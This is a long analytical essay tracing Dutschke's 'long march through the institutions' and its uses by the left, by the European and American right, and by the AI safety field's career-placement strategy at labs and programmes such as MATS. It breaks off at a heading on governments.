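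The speech praises visibly lawless deeds without saying which ones or how far they should go. Dutschke and Krahl borrowed the figure of the guerrilla from Guevara. They wanted to match his "propaganda of the shot" in the Third World with a "propaganda of the deed" in the rich countries, an old anarchist phrase that had covered assassinations as well as milder acts. Towards the end, though, the guerrilla becomes mainly an attitude. They said that refusing to comply in one's own institution requires a "guerrilla mentality", and that without it "integration and cynicism" would come next, so they had seen that an institution might absorb the people who entered it.

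Dutschke described the rest of the route in a filmed debate with the liberal sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, which Buden quotes at length. He called revolution "a long, complicated process, where one must become different". It had begun, he said, in "small esoteric circles". Systematic enlightenment and direct action would spread it to further minorities in and around the universities, then to schools, trade schools and engineering colleges, and finally to the factories, where workers were worried about their jobs. It would succeed only once a majority of the population had become conscious enough to stop accepting the existing situation.

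The summer of 1967 provided some evidence that the first step could work. So many students joined the SDS after Ohnesorg's death that, according to *Die politische Konzeption des Sozialistischen Deutschen Studentenbundes*, its problem became slowing the inflow rather than recruiting members. But the shock came from a killing that the SDS had neither planned nor wanted, and the recruits were students. Van Hüllen estimates that the SDS had at most 2,500 members when West Germany had 280,000 students. It could bring much larger crowds into the streets, but it was far from reaching factory workers.

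Dutschke did not intend the march as a series of reforms either. In his essay he blamed the old Social Democrats for the dream of "growing into" socialism. They had won real improvements, he wrote, but had built nothing that could defend them when conditions changed, and their party had become an election machine. He thought the workers' movement could have broken the ruling class's power in 1918 only by quickly and completely taking over and democratising industry, the administration, the courts and the army. In a future revolution, he wanted to dissolve the army and the civil service, so a student who took his advice and entered a ministry would have been working towards its abolition.

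His view of the other institutions was about as harsh. *Die Weltanschauung der Neuen Linken* (1968) quotes him as finding a new form of fascism in all the institutions of late capitalism, including the factory, the university, the school and the church. In a discussion in early 1968, the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim warned him that it was dangerous to use the word so broadly. Such broad use also created a practical problem, because an activist who considers both the parish church and the secret police fascist has no way of deciding which institutions are worth working in.

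Others soon gave the slogan a gentler meaning. *Radikalität, Scheinradikalität, Spielraum* (1969) uses it for a liberal "alternative to protest", in which mass enlightenment gradually widens people's freedom within the rules of evolutionary development. This version keeps Dutschke's idea of enlightenment but drops his direct action. Frost found a similarly peaceful reading among supporters of Jeremy Corbyn, who led the British Labour Party from 2015 to 2020.

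### Dahrendorf's objection

Dahrendorf had two complaints. He thought West Germany was ripe for reforms but in no sense in a revolutionary situation, and he called revolutionaries in such a country comical figures. He also objected to the form of Dutschke's theory. If you say that the way is very long and may take decades, he told Dutschke, "you make your opinions irrefutable", and he thought other people could then no longer discuss the theory.

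If most workers still vote for the Social Democrats ten years later, Dutschke can reply that the march has only just begun, and he can say the same after thirty years. Repeated failure then fits his theory as well as repeated success would. The philosopher Karl Popper had made much the same complaint about Marxism in general, that its followers could explain away any event that contradicted their predictions.

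Some of what Dutschke said in the debate makes his claims easier to test. He said that the student movement stood "at the end of a pre-revolutionary phase", a claim about the present that could turn out to be false. He admitted that students could not make the revolution themselves, and he said that it could succeed only if it did not first fail at the university. He had also given an order in which awareness should spread. If activists dominated the universities for ten years while nobody in the factories listened to them, his mechanism would have failed at its most important step, even though he had allowed it another twenty years. But he also predicted that there would be "no German revolution", only a worldwide process of emancipation. This weakens the test, because he could always blame a failure in Germany on the state of the rest of the world.

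Dutschke's essay contains a more basic answer. He quotes Marx's rebuke to impatient comrades, which told the workers they had 15, 20 or 50 years of civil wars ahead of them to change both their conditions and themselves. Dutschke emphasized the workers' need to change themselves. He believed that understanding society already changes it, and that people create minorities and majorities by acting. On this view, Dahrendorf was wrong to judge the long march as a forecast, because it is a plan.

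This reply is partly fair. Dahrendorf was wrong to treat the plan's length as a fault, since many worthwhile things take decades, but he was right that Dutschke had left himself no point at which he would have to admit defeat. Learning the violin may take ten years, but a student can tell after one year whether she is improving, and she can decide to stop. Dutschke gave the stages of his plan without dates, and he never said what result would make him abandon it.

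### Marcuse's version

In April 1968 a young far-right labourer shot Dutschke in Berlin. Dutschke survived with severe injuries and spent much of the rest of his life abroad. Britain took him in and later expelled him as an "undesirable alien". He died of his injuries in 1979. The SDS had fallen apart by 1970. The slogan's most important supporter in the following years was Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis and taught in the United States. Student radicals in both countries had read his *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), which argued that consumer society had absorbed working-class opposition, and Dutschke and Krahl had drawn on his work for their speech.

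In 1971 Marcuse wrote to Dutschke that he regarded the long march through the institutions as "the only effective way". A year later, in *Counterrevolution and Revolt*, he defined it as "working against the established institutions while working within them" and presented it as a way to extend the base of the student movement. He wanted people to do the job itself and learn from it, not simply to practise "boring from within", American radicals' term for joining the established unions to win control of them. They were to learn to program and read computers, teach at every level, use the mass media, organise production, design things, and recognise and avoid planned obsolescence, the practice of making goods that soon need replacing, while preserving "one's own consciousness in working with others".

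Dutschke had already made part of this argument. He had written that a revolution in an advanced country would need the country's engineers and economists, since someone would have to run the economy afterwards. Marcuse turned this into advice for ordinary working life. A radical who becomes a programmer, for instance, should become a good one, because she acquires knowledge that a different society would need and gets to know colleagues whom student meetings would never reach.

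Marcuse's definition leaves out direct action, which had been half of Dutschke's method. Students who had disrupted lectures would now learn to teach. This was much easier to carry out, at least where employers allowed it. In the year the book appeared, West Germany began to vet applicants for public jobs for their political loyalty. But Marcuse does not explain how doing a job well becomes working against the institution, or how people are to keep their convictions through decades of salaries and promotions. Dutschke and Krahl had at least proposed repeated open refusal, which would regularly remind an activist which side she was on, though it might also get her dismissed.

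Marcuse's partial answer was **counter-institutions**, independent bodies such as alternative media and schools, built alongside the established ones. He saw building them as part of the long march. The movement had wanted them for years, he wrote, but a lack of money had left them weak and of poor quality, and they now had to become competitive. He cared most about radical media. He thought the left was isolated largely because it lacked equal access to the large media chains, which supplied the public with what he called both information and indoctrination.

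Here he was close to what Dutschke had planned in 1967. Frost thinks that Dutschke was as interested in founding such bodies as in entering existing ones, and the *Spiegel* interview supports him. In *Rudi Dutschke Demands the Expropriation of the Springer Press Empire* (1967), the English translation from German History in Documents and Images, Dutschke announces that on the day of a planned protest the students will publish their own newspapers for all sections of the population. He also describes a counter-university, which in one form would supplement the existing university. Doctoral students, assistants and professors would teach subjects that the university had ignored, such as the Chinese Revolution and what it meant for current debates. Elsewhere he proposed "institute associations" of six to ten people to study and do research together and help one another.

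Counter-institutions could help people on the long march by reaching a public that otherwise read Springer's papers, and by giving a teacher or civil servant a circle of friends whose good opinion did not depend on her employer. Small study groups can provide that circle on almost no money, but reaching Springer's readers is expensive. Marcuse does not say who would pay for a competitive radical newspaper, and one that has to win readers from *Bild* will come under some of the same commercial pressures.

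### Where the long march departs from Gramsci

Buden considers the two strategies essentially the same because they share a goal, a revolutionary transformation of the world, and a method, a slow struggle over what people believe. He is right that they share both. But Gramsci and Dutschke gave different answers to other questions a movement has to settle: who should act, how they should organise, and what they should do with the institutions in the end.

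Gramsci believed the working class had to act, in alliance with the peasants. Dutschke began with students because he thought the ruling order had integrated the workers. He hoped to reach the factories as a final step, and he expected much of the revolutionary energy to come from Asia, Africa and Latin America. In Gramsci's terms, he had intellectuals without a class behind them, like the Action Party in the Risorgimento. Dutschke could answer that the workers would join later. Marcuse's advice was mainly for educated people about to start a career.

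Gramsci relied on his mass party to send people where it needed them and hold them to a common line. Dutschke and Krahl rejected this kind of organisation. They mocked the SDS itself for imitating parties whose executives administered a list of paying members, and they called organisation a "problem of revolutionary existence", meaning that members had to stake their own lives on their politics. Small groups of friends cannot decide for a whole movement when to advance or retreat, though they may well inspire more commitment than a party branch. After 1970, a student who went to work in a school or a ministry no longer had even the SDS to answer to.

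Gramsci gave direct attack only a partial role, whereas Dutschke needed confrontation from the start because he thought people learned things from it that they could not learn from books. The long march is therefore a poor example of a pure war of position.

Gramsci and Dutschke differed most over the institutions themselves. Gramsci wanted to found a new state, and the schools, unions and newspapers that his party won would help it govern. Dutschke wanted to go through the institutions and leave them behind. Van Hüllen reports that in 1967 Dutschke and his friends were drafting models for a republic of councils in West Berlin, and did not think it worth mentioning that Soviet guards divisions surrounded the city. Marcuse's definition gives no endpoint, so people who never wanted a revolution could follow it too.

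## The right's use of the idea, as a method and as an accusation

Some thinkers on the right adopted the strategy to change a culture they believed they had lost. Some, sometimes the same people, also accused the left of having already carried it out.

### From street activism to metapolitics

The method comes from young French nationalists who had fought to keep Algeria French. Alain de Benoist, born in 1943, wrote for their papers under a pen name and supported the OAS, an underground army that used bombings and assassinations to try to prevent Algerian independence. According to *Alain de Benoist and the New Right* (Camus, 2019), he was among those who gave up street activism as useless after Algeria became independent in 1962 and decided to work on ideas. He came to believe that the great revolutions had only put into practice a change that had already taken place in people's minds.

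In January 1968 de Benoist and about forty others founded GRECE, the Research and Study Group for European Civilisation, whose French initials spell the word for Greece. The founders had first been in contact in November 1967, months before that year's student revolt. Duranton-Crabol (1988), in *La « nouvelle droite » entre printemps et automne (1968-1986)*, the first history of the group, concludes that its founding owed very little to May 1968 and a great deal to Algeria. Its critics and some of its admirers still present it as a reply to the revolt. Green European Journal's *Metapolitics and the Battle for Europe's Future*, for example, dates its formation to May, while the students were on the streets. The revolt did help GRECE afterwards, because some of the professors it frightened joined the group. Other recruits were people who still admired the wartime Vichy regime and felt freer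 to say so once de Gaulle had gone.

GRECE called its work **metapolitics**, meaning changing ideas and culture as a precondition for political power. Ekeman's *On Gramscianism of the Right* traces the word to German liberal thinkers and the French counter-revolutionary Joseph de Maistre, and finds no sign that Gramsci used it. Moos's *Les intellectuels de la Nouvelle Droite et la religion* (2005) describes the plan as winning cultural power through a right-wing counter-culture so as to take political power eventually.

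In practice this meant behaving like academics. GRECE started a journal, *Nouvelle École*, with a print run of 500, and from 1970 gave it a committee of patrons that included university professors. A second magazine, *Éléments*, went on public sale in 1973. GRECE also held annual colloquia, ran a publishing house, and had branches mainly in university towns.

GRECE also warned its members in 1969 against "outdated vocabulary", which Bar-On (2015), in *Alain de Benoist*, takes to mean words that would remind people of fascism, colonialism or antisemitism. De Benoist had praised white rule in Rhodesia in the 1960s, but by 1974 he was saying that every race was superior and had its own genius. The group went on to argue for a "right to difference", under which each people should preserve its culture by not mixing with others. This let the group argue for keeping peoples apart without having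 to claim that one was better than another.

Bar-On calls the result neo-fascism with a human face. Camus believes that de Benoist did change his mind, although *Manipulation médiatique et obsession identitaire chez Alain de Benoist* points out that he never stopped writing for the far-right press. De Benoist's sincerity matters much more for judging the man than for judging the method, because the new vocabulary could gain acceptance in respectable circles whether or not he meant it.

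GRECE's ideas reached their widest audience between 1977 and 1981. The conservative press owner Robert Hersant launched *Le Figaro Magazine* in 1978, and its editor, Louis Pauwels, published de Benoist and a team of other GRECE writers. By 1981 the magazine was distributing more than 500,000 copies, whereas GRECE had only one or two thousand members in the 1970s. GRECE also found listeners among people close to President Giscard d'Estaing, including his former interior minister Michel Poniatowski.

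In June 1979 *Le Monde* published an article on GRECE and its networks, and other papers published hundreds more over the summer. The press called the group the "New Right", a label that its own collective essay, *New Right or New Culture*, accepts only with reservations. The publicity made the group famous, then caused trouble because it embarrassed some supporters at work. The decisive break came after the left won the 1981 elections, when de Benoist announced that if he had to choose, he preferred the Soviet camp to American liberalism, because it was less hostile to distinct peoples. This position followed from his doctrine, but it horrified conservative readers. By the end of 1982 GRECE had lost nearly all its access to the mainstream press.

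The method worked very well for a few years, but GRECE could reach the public this way only as long as the owner and the editor allowed it. Camus thinks that mainstream conservatives never really accepted the group and sometimes used its members as ghost-writers. If he is right, the relationship looks more like Gramsci's trasformismo, with the established party taking what it could use, than like a conquest by GRECE.

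### What GRECE kept of Gramsci and what it dropped

In November 1981, six months after François Mitterrand became president, GRECE held a conference called "For a right-wing Gramscianism". De Benoist's circle later denied that metapolitics was a strategy for imposing hegemony, which is hard to reconcile with that title.

GRECE kept three of Gramsci's ideas fairly intact: that people obey partly because they share their rulers' assumptions, that intellectuals form and spread those assumptions, and that changing them takes a very long time. But it dropped nearly everything that connected these ideas to the rest of his theory. It rejected class as a Marxist category and thought in terms of peoples. It chose to be a club, while Gramsci had wanted a mass party. It also had no programme of economic reform, which he had thought essential. De Benoist criticised capitalism more and more sharply, but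 for erasing differences between cultures, and he offered no group a material reason to follow him.

The conference speech by Pierre Vial, GRECE's secretary-general, shows these gaps clearly. In the speech, translated by a sympathiser as *The Ideas That Led the World* (Vial, 2024), he argues that ideas lead the world when intellectuals carry them as both fighters and missionaries, and recalls a joke that GRECE meant to be a sort of collective Marx. His first example is the early Church, which won over educated Romans before it gained political power. Gramsci had admired the Church for keeping its simple members as well as its educated ones, but GRECE said openly that it wanted to gather the country's elite.

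Vial's other examples are nineteenth- and early twentieth-century nationalists whom he calls awakeners of peoples. They include Patrick Pearse, who founded a school near Dublin in 1908 and led an armed rising in 1916, and Giuseppe Mazzini, who spread books and newspapers through Italy and kept telling his followers to sow the good word. Mazzini is an awkward example for a Gramscian to choose, because Gramsci used Mazzini's Action Party to show how such a movement fails.

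The harshest criticism of this kind came from Guillaume Faye, who had been GRECE's second-in-command in the 1970s and left in the mid-1980s. In *Archeofuturism* (1998), he wrote that he and his colleagues had never read Gramsci, and so did not know that Gramsci's cultural battle went together with a political and an economic one. According to a Fair Observer article on his legacy, Faye regretted that GRECE had never joined forces with Jean-Marie Le Pen's National Front. He defined metapolitics as an indispensable complement to direct political action that could never replace it.

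Faye was right about Gramsci, but it is less clear that his own remedy was any closer to the original. Ekeman suggests that de Benoist read Gramsci as a Hegelian who gave ideas the leading role, while Faye read him as a Marxist. Yet what Faye called a return to the real was largely a return to race. He restored the party and the propaganda, but replaced Gramsci's working class with the European people and the employers with immigrants. In 2000, de Benoist disowned Faye's book on Islam as strongly racist.

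Some members had acted on Faye's criticism before he made it. Ekeman counts twenty to thirty who left for the National Front as it grew in the 1980s. Jean-Yves Le Gallou, an early GRECE member, became a National Front politician and is usually credited with "national preference", the demand that citizens should come before foreigners for jobs and benefits. Bar-On considers de Benoist's influence on such parties large and still growing. Camus calls de Benoist's use of Gramsci "a mixed success" and notes that under Marine Le Pen the party wanted to assimilate minorities into a single French culture, nearly the opposite of the right to difference. The party took on GRECE's vocabulary and some of its members, but not most of its doctrine. It is hard to credit GRECE with much of the wider turn against immigration, since this also happened in countries such as Britain, where Camus describes the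 group's reception as marginal.

Later activists adopted Faye's broader version. The American white nationalist Greg Johnson reprinted Faye's criticism at length. By the time of the alt-right, the online far right of the 2010s, a publisher's editor could describe taping a provocative sign to a campus lamppost as a metapolitical act. When the term covers both a 590-page anthology and a sign on a lamppost, it no longer distinguishes a strategy from any other publicity. Some of the older practice survives. *Reading and Education Programs of the New Right in France and Germany* (Ruhe and Wortmann, 2026) describes reading lists, anthologies and courses that place canonical literature within an ethno-nationalist view of the world.

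### Samuel Francis and the American version

Samuel Francis, a columnist for the conservative *Washington Times*, brought the method to the United States in the early 1990s. The newspaper later dismissed him for racist statements. According to Jacobin's *How the Right Hijacked Antonio Gramsci* (2025), he was cheerfully open about relying on something "cooked up in the brain of a dying communist theoretician". He thought that American conservatives knew what they wanted to conserve but had no idea how. In his view, they won elections but could not govern as they liked, because liberals controlled the institutions that shaped what people considered normal.

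Unlike GRECE, Francis kept class in his analysis. According to *Class Power, Again*, a critical essay in Crisis Magazine, he complained that earlier conservative thinkers had trusted the power of ideas without a political base, and so had missed a shift of power from one elite to another. He wanted to build his own base from "Middle American Radicals", white working- and lower-middle-class voters who felt squeezed between a managerial elite above them and the poor below. He thought the right should work in schools, churches, clubs, police forces and even labour unions until these voters understood their position. He rejected what he called a Fabian quest for a career in the bureaucracy, meaning the hope of changing the state by getting jobs in it.

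Francis's strategy is much closer to Gramsci than anything GRECE produced. It has a class, ordinary institutions in which to organise it, and a definite task for intellectuals. *Crisis Magazine* doubted that anyone could get far by "projecting imaginary new political classes", and in 1992 that looked like a fair criticism, because Patrick Buchanan, whom Francis supported, lost every Republican primary. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 suggests that the voters Francis described did exist. But Trump won them without the patient work in clubs and unions that Francis had thought necessary, so the result supports Francis's analysis of the class more than his plan for organising it.

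### Politicians who cite Gramsci

A few days before the first round of the French presidential election of 2007, Nicolas Sarkozy told *Le Figaro* that he had adopted Gramsci's analysis that power is won through ideas. He said that no one on the right had openly fought that battle before, but de Benoist had already done so.

Since then, references to Gramsci on the right have become almost ordinary. The Dutch politician Thierry Baudet has called him a far greater revolutionary than Lenin because he understood the need "to get into the institutions of society". That is Dutschke's slogan, which Baudet, like many others, has merged with Gramsci's theory. In Brazil, the writer Olavo de Carvalho proposed four successive steps, which he thought would take twenty years in all. Intellectuals would agree on a diagnosis, raise money, form a body of militants, and send them into society. Some of his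 followers obtained influential posts under Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019.

Javier Milei told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that the right had to fight a culture war every day, because the left had no problem getting inside the state and using "Gramsci's techniques". As president of Argentina, he made the same argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, saying that "woke" ideology had colonised parties, universities, media and international organisations. In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's first culture minister, Gennaro Sangiuliano, complained of the left's cultural hegemony. His successor, Alessandro Giuli, took office in September 2024, a few months after publishing *Gramsci è vivo* ("Gramsci Is Alive").

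These politicians mostly reduce Gramsci to the claim that ideas come first. They also tend to reverse his order of events. A culture minister who wants to break the left's hold on museums and broadcasters can appoint new directors without waiting decades for public consent. In Greece in 2013, the conservative politician Makis Voridis cited Gramsci to justify closing the public broadcaster.

France offers a rough comparison between politicians who talk about Gramsci and those who do not. Éric Zemmour, one of the keenest advocates of the cultural battle, ran for president in 2022 and won 7 per cent of the vote. Marine Le Pen, who campaigned mainly on the cost of living, won 23 per cent. François Bousquet, the editor of *Éléments*, has since complained that her party, the National Rally, does not fight the cultural battle. An article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire replies that he is judging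 the party by a theory its leaders do not hold. Bousquet could answer that Le Pen benefited from the work of others, especially the television channels on which Zemmour became famous. That is possible, but a party can evidently do well without believing in metapolitics.

### The accusation that the left's march succeeded

Conservative writers often move directly from recommending the method to accusing the left of using it. The Hudson Institute's *Waging the War for Cultural Hegemony*, a republished commentary, says Gramsci was correct that those who want major social change must first fight for cultural hegemony. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books describes the same writings as a vision of totalitarianism in which resistance to progressive culture would become impossible. The reasoning is that if the left won by this method, the method works and the right should learn it.

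Whether the left did win by it is a separate question, and three writers have made the case in rather different ways.

Helmut Schelsky, one of West Germany's best-known sociologists, published his essay on the "strategy of overcoming the system" in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in December 1971. He treated Dutschke's slogan as a serious plan. In his account, the radicals had understood that West German workers would not revolt and that a modern society depends on the institutions that give people their education, information and sense of meaning. A small minority could take over these institutions from within. They would start with the universities and teacher-training colleges, because these supplied the staff for schools, the media and the churches. They would use "democratisation", which gave students and junior staff votes on committees that professors had previously controlled.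 Liberals would find this embarrassing to oppose, and the state would continue to pay everyone's salaries.

The strongest form of this argument is that teachers train other teachers, so a few hundred appointments at the right point can affect millions of children twenty years later, without a majority ever voting for the change. Dutschke had also announced the radicals' intentions on television, so Schelsky did not have to guess at them. But he attributed a single strategy to people who by then had no common organisation. Many of the most committed members of the SDS had left to found tiny communist parties and agitate in factories. The main route he described also proved less open than he feared, because in 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that professors must keep the decisive say over research and appointments.

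Schelsky later changed the argument. In *Die Arbeit tun die anderen* ("Others Do the Work", 1975), he described intellectuals as a new class, a kind of priesthood that lives by supplying meaning to the people who produce goods. If that is right, teachers and journalists will tend towards certain views even without a long march through the institutions, because those views raise their standing.

In *The Long March* (2000), the American art critic and editor Roger Kimball argues that the radicals of the 1960s captured the country's moral and cultural life, though they failed to overthrow the government. By this he means its sexual manners, its idea of art, and its respect for learning and self-restraint. He mainly blames writers, from the Beat poets to Norman Mailer, Susan Sontag and Marcuse, who in his account won by being read and imitated. He also blames the liberals who ran the universities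 for giving way when students occupied buildings, which he says they did because they half believed the students were right.

Kimball's version does not depend on cadres or a central plan, so the objection that weakens Schelsky's does not apply to it. His best point is that a revolution can change people's habits after failing everywhere else, and that the winners may then deny that anything has happened. He is less convincing about causes. The contraceptive pill, rising incomes, television and the huge growth of higher education all pushed in the same direction during those years, and sexual morals also changed in countries where hardly anyone had read Mailer. Because Kimball studies only the writers, he cannot show how much of the change they caused.

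Christopher Rufo, an American activist and journalist, offers the most specific account. *America's Cultural Revolution* (2023) follows four thinkers: Marcuse, his student Angela Davis, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and the law professor Derrick Bell. Rufo writes that after the violence of the early 1970s failed, their followers moved into universities and turned their ideas into academic fields. Graduates then took the ideas into schools, government agencies and company personnel departments, where offices for diversity, equity and inclusion wrote them into training and hiring rules. Rufo had become known for publishing leaked training materials of this kind, and he could show that phrases from once obscure law-review articles were appearing in official documents.

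That evidence shows where some of the language came from, but not that believers in the theory captured the organisations that used it. The sociologist Frank Dobbin has argued that American personnel managers built equal-opportunity programmes from the 1960s onwards largely because civil rights law was vague and their employers feared lawsuits. Large companies adopted the newer vocabulary quickly after 2020, and several of them, including Walmart and Meta, dropped much of it within months in late 2024 and early 2025. Institutions that had really accepted a new view of the world would probably have resisted more. Rufo's argument is stronger for the university departments where followers of his four thinkers had tenure, and weakest for the claim in his subtitle that the radical left "conquered everything".

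### "Cultural Marxism"

Historians sometimes use the phrase "cultural Marxism" neutrally, for British Marxists who wrote about working-class culture. Proponents of the conspiracy theory of the same name claim that the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and sociologists that included Adorno and Marcuse, set out to destroy Western civilisation by undermining the family, Christianity and national loyalty. They see feminism, gay rights and multiculturalism as the stages of this plan. An early version appeared in 1992 in a magazine of the Lyndon LaRouche movement, an American political sect. William Lind of the Free Congress Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, popularised it at the end of the decade.

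Most of the School's leading members were Jewish, and Lind stressed this in a 2002 speech to a gathering of Holocaust deniers. The manifesto of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who murdered 77 people in July 2011, included long passages copied from a pamphlet that Lind had edited.

The School's history fits badly with the theory that its members devised one plan together. When students occupied its institute in Frankfurt in January 1969, Adorno and his colleagues called the police, who arrested Krahl, Adorno's student and Dutschke's co-author. Marcuse wrote from California to say that Adorno was on the wrong side.

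The accusation differs from the conspiracy theory in the kind of cause it proposes, not in how much influence it attributes to the left. Schelsky, Kimball and Rufo name people who stated their aims in public, and they describe visible ways in which ideas spread, such as appointments, books and committee votes. A historian can check each of these and may find that it mattered less than they say. The conspiracy theory assumes a hidden common purpose and treats any later change its holders dislike as proof of it, so no evidence can count against it. People who reason this way can easily go on to blame Jews as a group.

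Writers on the right differed in how much influence they attributed to Gramsci. Francis held racist views, yet he wrote that he did not claim the people who had seized cultural power in America had consciously followed Gramsci, and that their revolution had begun long before anyone there had heard of him. Carvalho was much less careful. In 1994 he called the Brazilian left's conversion to Gramsci the most relevant fact in the country's history over the previous thirty years, even though Brazil had been a military dictatorship for about two decades of that period.

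### How much the right owes to Gramsci

Scholars disagree about whether any of this should be called Gramscian. Some specialists in international relations argue that the right has deliberately and very effectively borrowed from Gramsci for about half a century. They cite statements by de Benoist, Francis, Carvalho and others, and argue that the borrowing gives scattered movements in many countries a shared sense of strategy. They acknowledge that the right uses his ideas loosely and for its own purposes.

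Bures (2023), in *The Intellectual as Culture Warrior*, argues that Gramsci's influence on the European New Right is only supposed, and that research on the American "culture wars" explains the movement's activities better than any reading of Gramsci does. He treats metapolitics as part of a broad backlash on both sides of the Atlantic against the left's successes in the 1960s, and describes the movement's intellectuals as specialists in demonising opponents and in using the tools of public debate.

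Faye's confession is strong evidence for Bures's argument, though Faye had left GRECE on bad terms and enjoyed embarrassing it. GRECE's omission of class, party and the economy is also strong evidence, because a theory of hegemony without them is little more than the belief that ideas matter, which de Benoist could have found in many conservative authors. He has named the royalist Action Française and the Frankfurt School among his inspirations. American activists who have never read Gramsci's notebooks fight over school curricula and museum exhibitions in much the same way.

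But if Duranton-Crabol is right, the founders of GRECE turned to ideas because they had lost Algeria, before there was a student revolt to react against. Bures's backlash explanation therefore fits the group's growth after 1968 better than its origin. Francis is also hard to explain this way, because he took from Gramsci the parts that GRECE had rejected.

GRECE and most of the politicians seem to have used Gramsci as a respectable name for what they were already doing or wanted to do. The name reassured discouraged activists that writing for a small journal was a serious way to fight, and it let them present themselves as students of the left's supposed success. None of this shows that the method delivers power. Most of the right-wing leaders who cite Gramsci in office won elections first and turned to culture afterwards.

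## AI safety's strategy of placing people in labs, governments and universities

Gramsci, Dutschke and GRECE wanted to change what a whole population took for granted. The AI safety field has mostly tried to reach far fewer people. Its members fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them, and that this could end in human extinction. Very few organisations can build such systems. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing and a dedicated team of expensive engineers. If so few organisations will make the decisive choices, it matters a great deal who works in them and in the governments that could restrain them.

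AI safety's **placement strategy** is to get like-minded people into jobs in labs, governments and universities. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game". Much of the money and many of the recruits come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. The field's best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Transformer reports that it has put more than $205 million into work on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

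### The case for going inside

The fullest public statement of the reasoning is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. The article points out that the leading companies employ many of the people who will most influence how AI turns out. A safety researcher inside such a company may get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she would outside. Someone who writes safety procedures there can talk to the people who will have to follow them. The article also argues that a person can reduce risk inside a company that is making the world more dangerous overall, for instance by protecting its models from theft.

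A company can also influence its rivals by example. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the precautions it would take as its models gained dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example contributed. The timing fits, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, so at least part of the pressure came from government.

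When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years, he gave a more personal version of the case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His new job is to help write the document describing how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and believes Anthropic could play a part in that. He is going anyway because he thinks companies at the front of the field can do some useful things that nobody else can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that he might join a company he considered harmful on balance, provided his own work there did good.

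Carlsmith considers an objection that Dutschke would have recognised. If the most important task is to restrain AI companies, it is better done from outside, because the companies have strong reasons to resist. He replies that the world also needs people to learn how to make powerful systems safe, since any pause only buys time for that. He also thinks that companies can help bring restraint about by sharing evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation. This second point depends on what the companies do. One reader of the essay remarked that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views, but that the company's lobbying did not appear to follow them.

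### AI companies

80,000 Hours recommends jobs at AI companies in safety research, governance, security and the design of release policies. Most other jobs at an AI company, including sales, recruitment and the engineering of larger models, mainly help it move faster, and the charity advises people to avoid them unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. Its rule of thumb is to turn down work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform society, though it allows exceptions.

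An anonymous adviser quoted by the charity defends taking such work for a while. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the effort to make AI more capable. The adviser argues that this person might later lead a new area of safety research, which would be worth much more. But this calculation assumes that a new employee contributes as much as the average conference author. The charity undermines that assumption when it discusses whether someone else would do the job anyway. A company offers a post to the candidate it expects to do it best, and high salaries suggest that such people are scarce. Someone good enough to lead safety research would probably also contribute more than the average author to the company's other work.

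80,000 Hours has become more cautious about recommending that people join AI companies to influence them from within, the part of its advice closest to a long march. An earlier version of the advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as an advantage. The charity now says that influencing a company's culture or decisions should probably not be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus. Koehler (2024) announced the revision in a forum post, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, and explained that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned about such jobs. In that year OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, and several senior safety staff had resigned.

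80,000 Hours gives advice similar to Marcuse's to those who do want to change their employer's mind. It says they should choose their battles and spend almost all their time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a strong performer. Arguing badly for caution can leave colleagues more convinced that the case for it is weak.

Training programmes supply many of the recruits. The largest with published results is probably MATS, which began in late 2021 and pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers, mainly in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows get 12 weeks of research with a stipend of $1,250 a week, housing help, meals and $2,000 a week for computing. More than 80 per cent then get a further six to twelve months of funded research. MATS says its purpose is to remove a bottleneck in the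 supply of talent. It also invites applications from policy professionals with backgrounds in fields such as national security. In 2026 it moved to three intakes a year. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

By September 2026, 631 people had taken part in MATS. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and it lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several university groups among their employers. When MATS announced its summer 2026 programme, 446 people had taken part. It said then that about 80 per cent of alumni worked in these fields and around 10 per cent had co-founded safety start-ups.

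These figures show how many people stay in the field, but not how many hold influential jobs, since a graduate at a small non-profit counts as much as one who decides when Google DeepMind releases a model. They probably also overstate retention a little, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer its questionnaires. In a 2024 survey that Richards summarised, 78 per cent of the alumni who replied worked on alignment, but only 46 per cent of those eligible had replied. A few alumni had gone to work on AI capabilities. MATS recorded two who described their work as pretraining at Anthropic. Models acquire most of their general abilities in pretraining, so it is the kind of work that 80,000 Hours is most wary of.

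Some experienced researchers join the companies without going through a programme. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, spent several months in 2025 deciding between Anthropic, a new non-profit for which he had potential funders, and, more briefly, a university post. He writes in *Career Update* that he chose Anthropic mainly because he could have the most impact in the near term at a company that trains large models.

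### Governments

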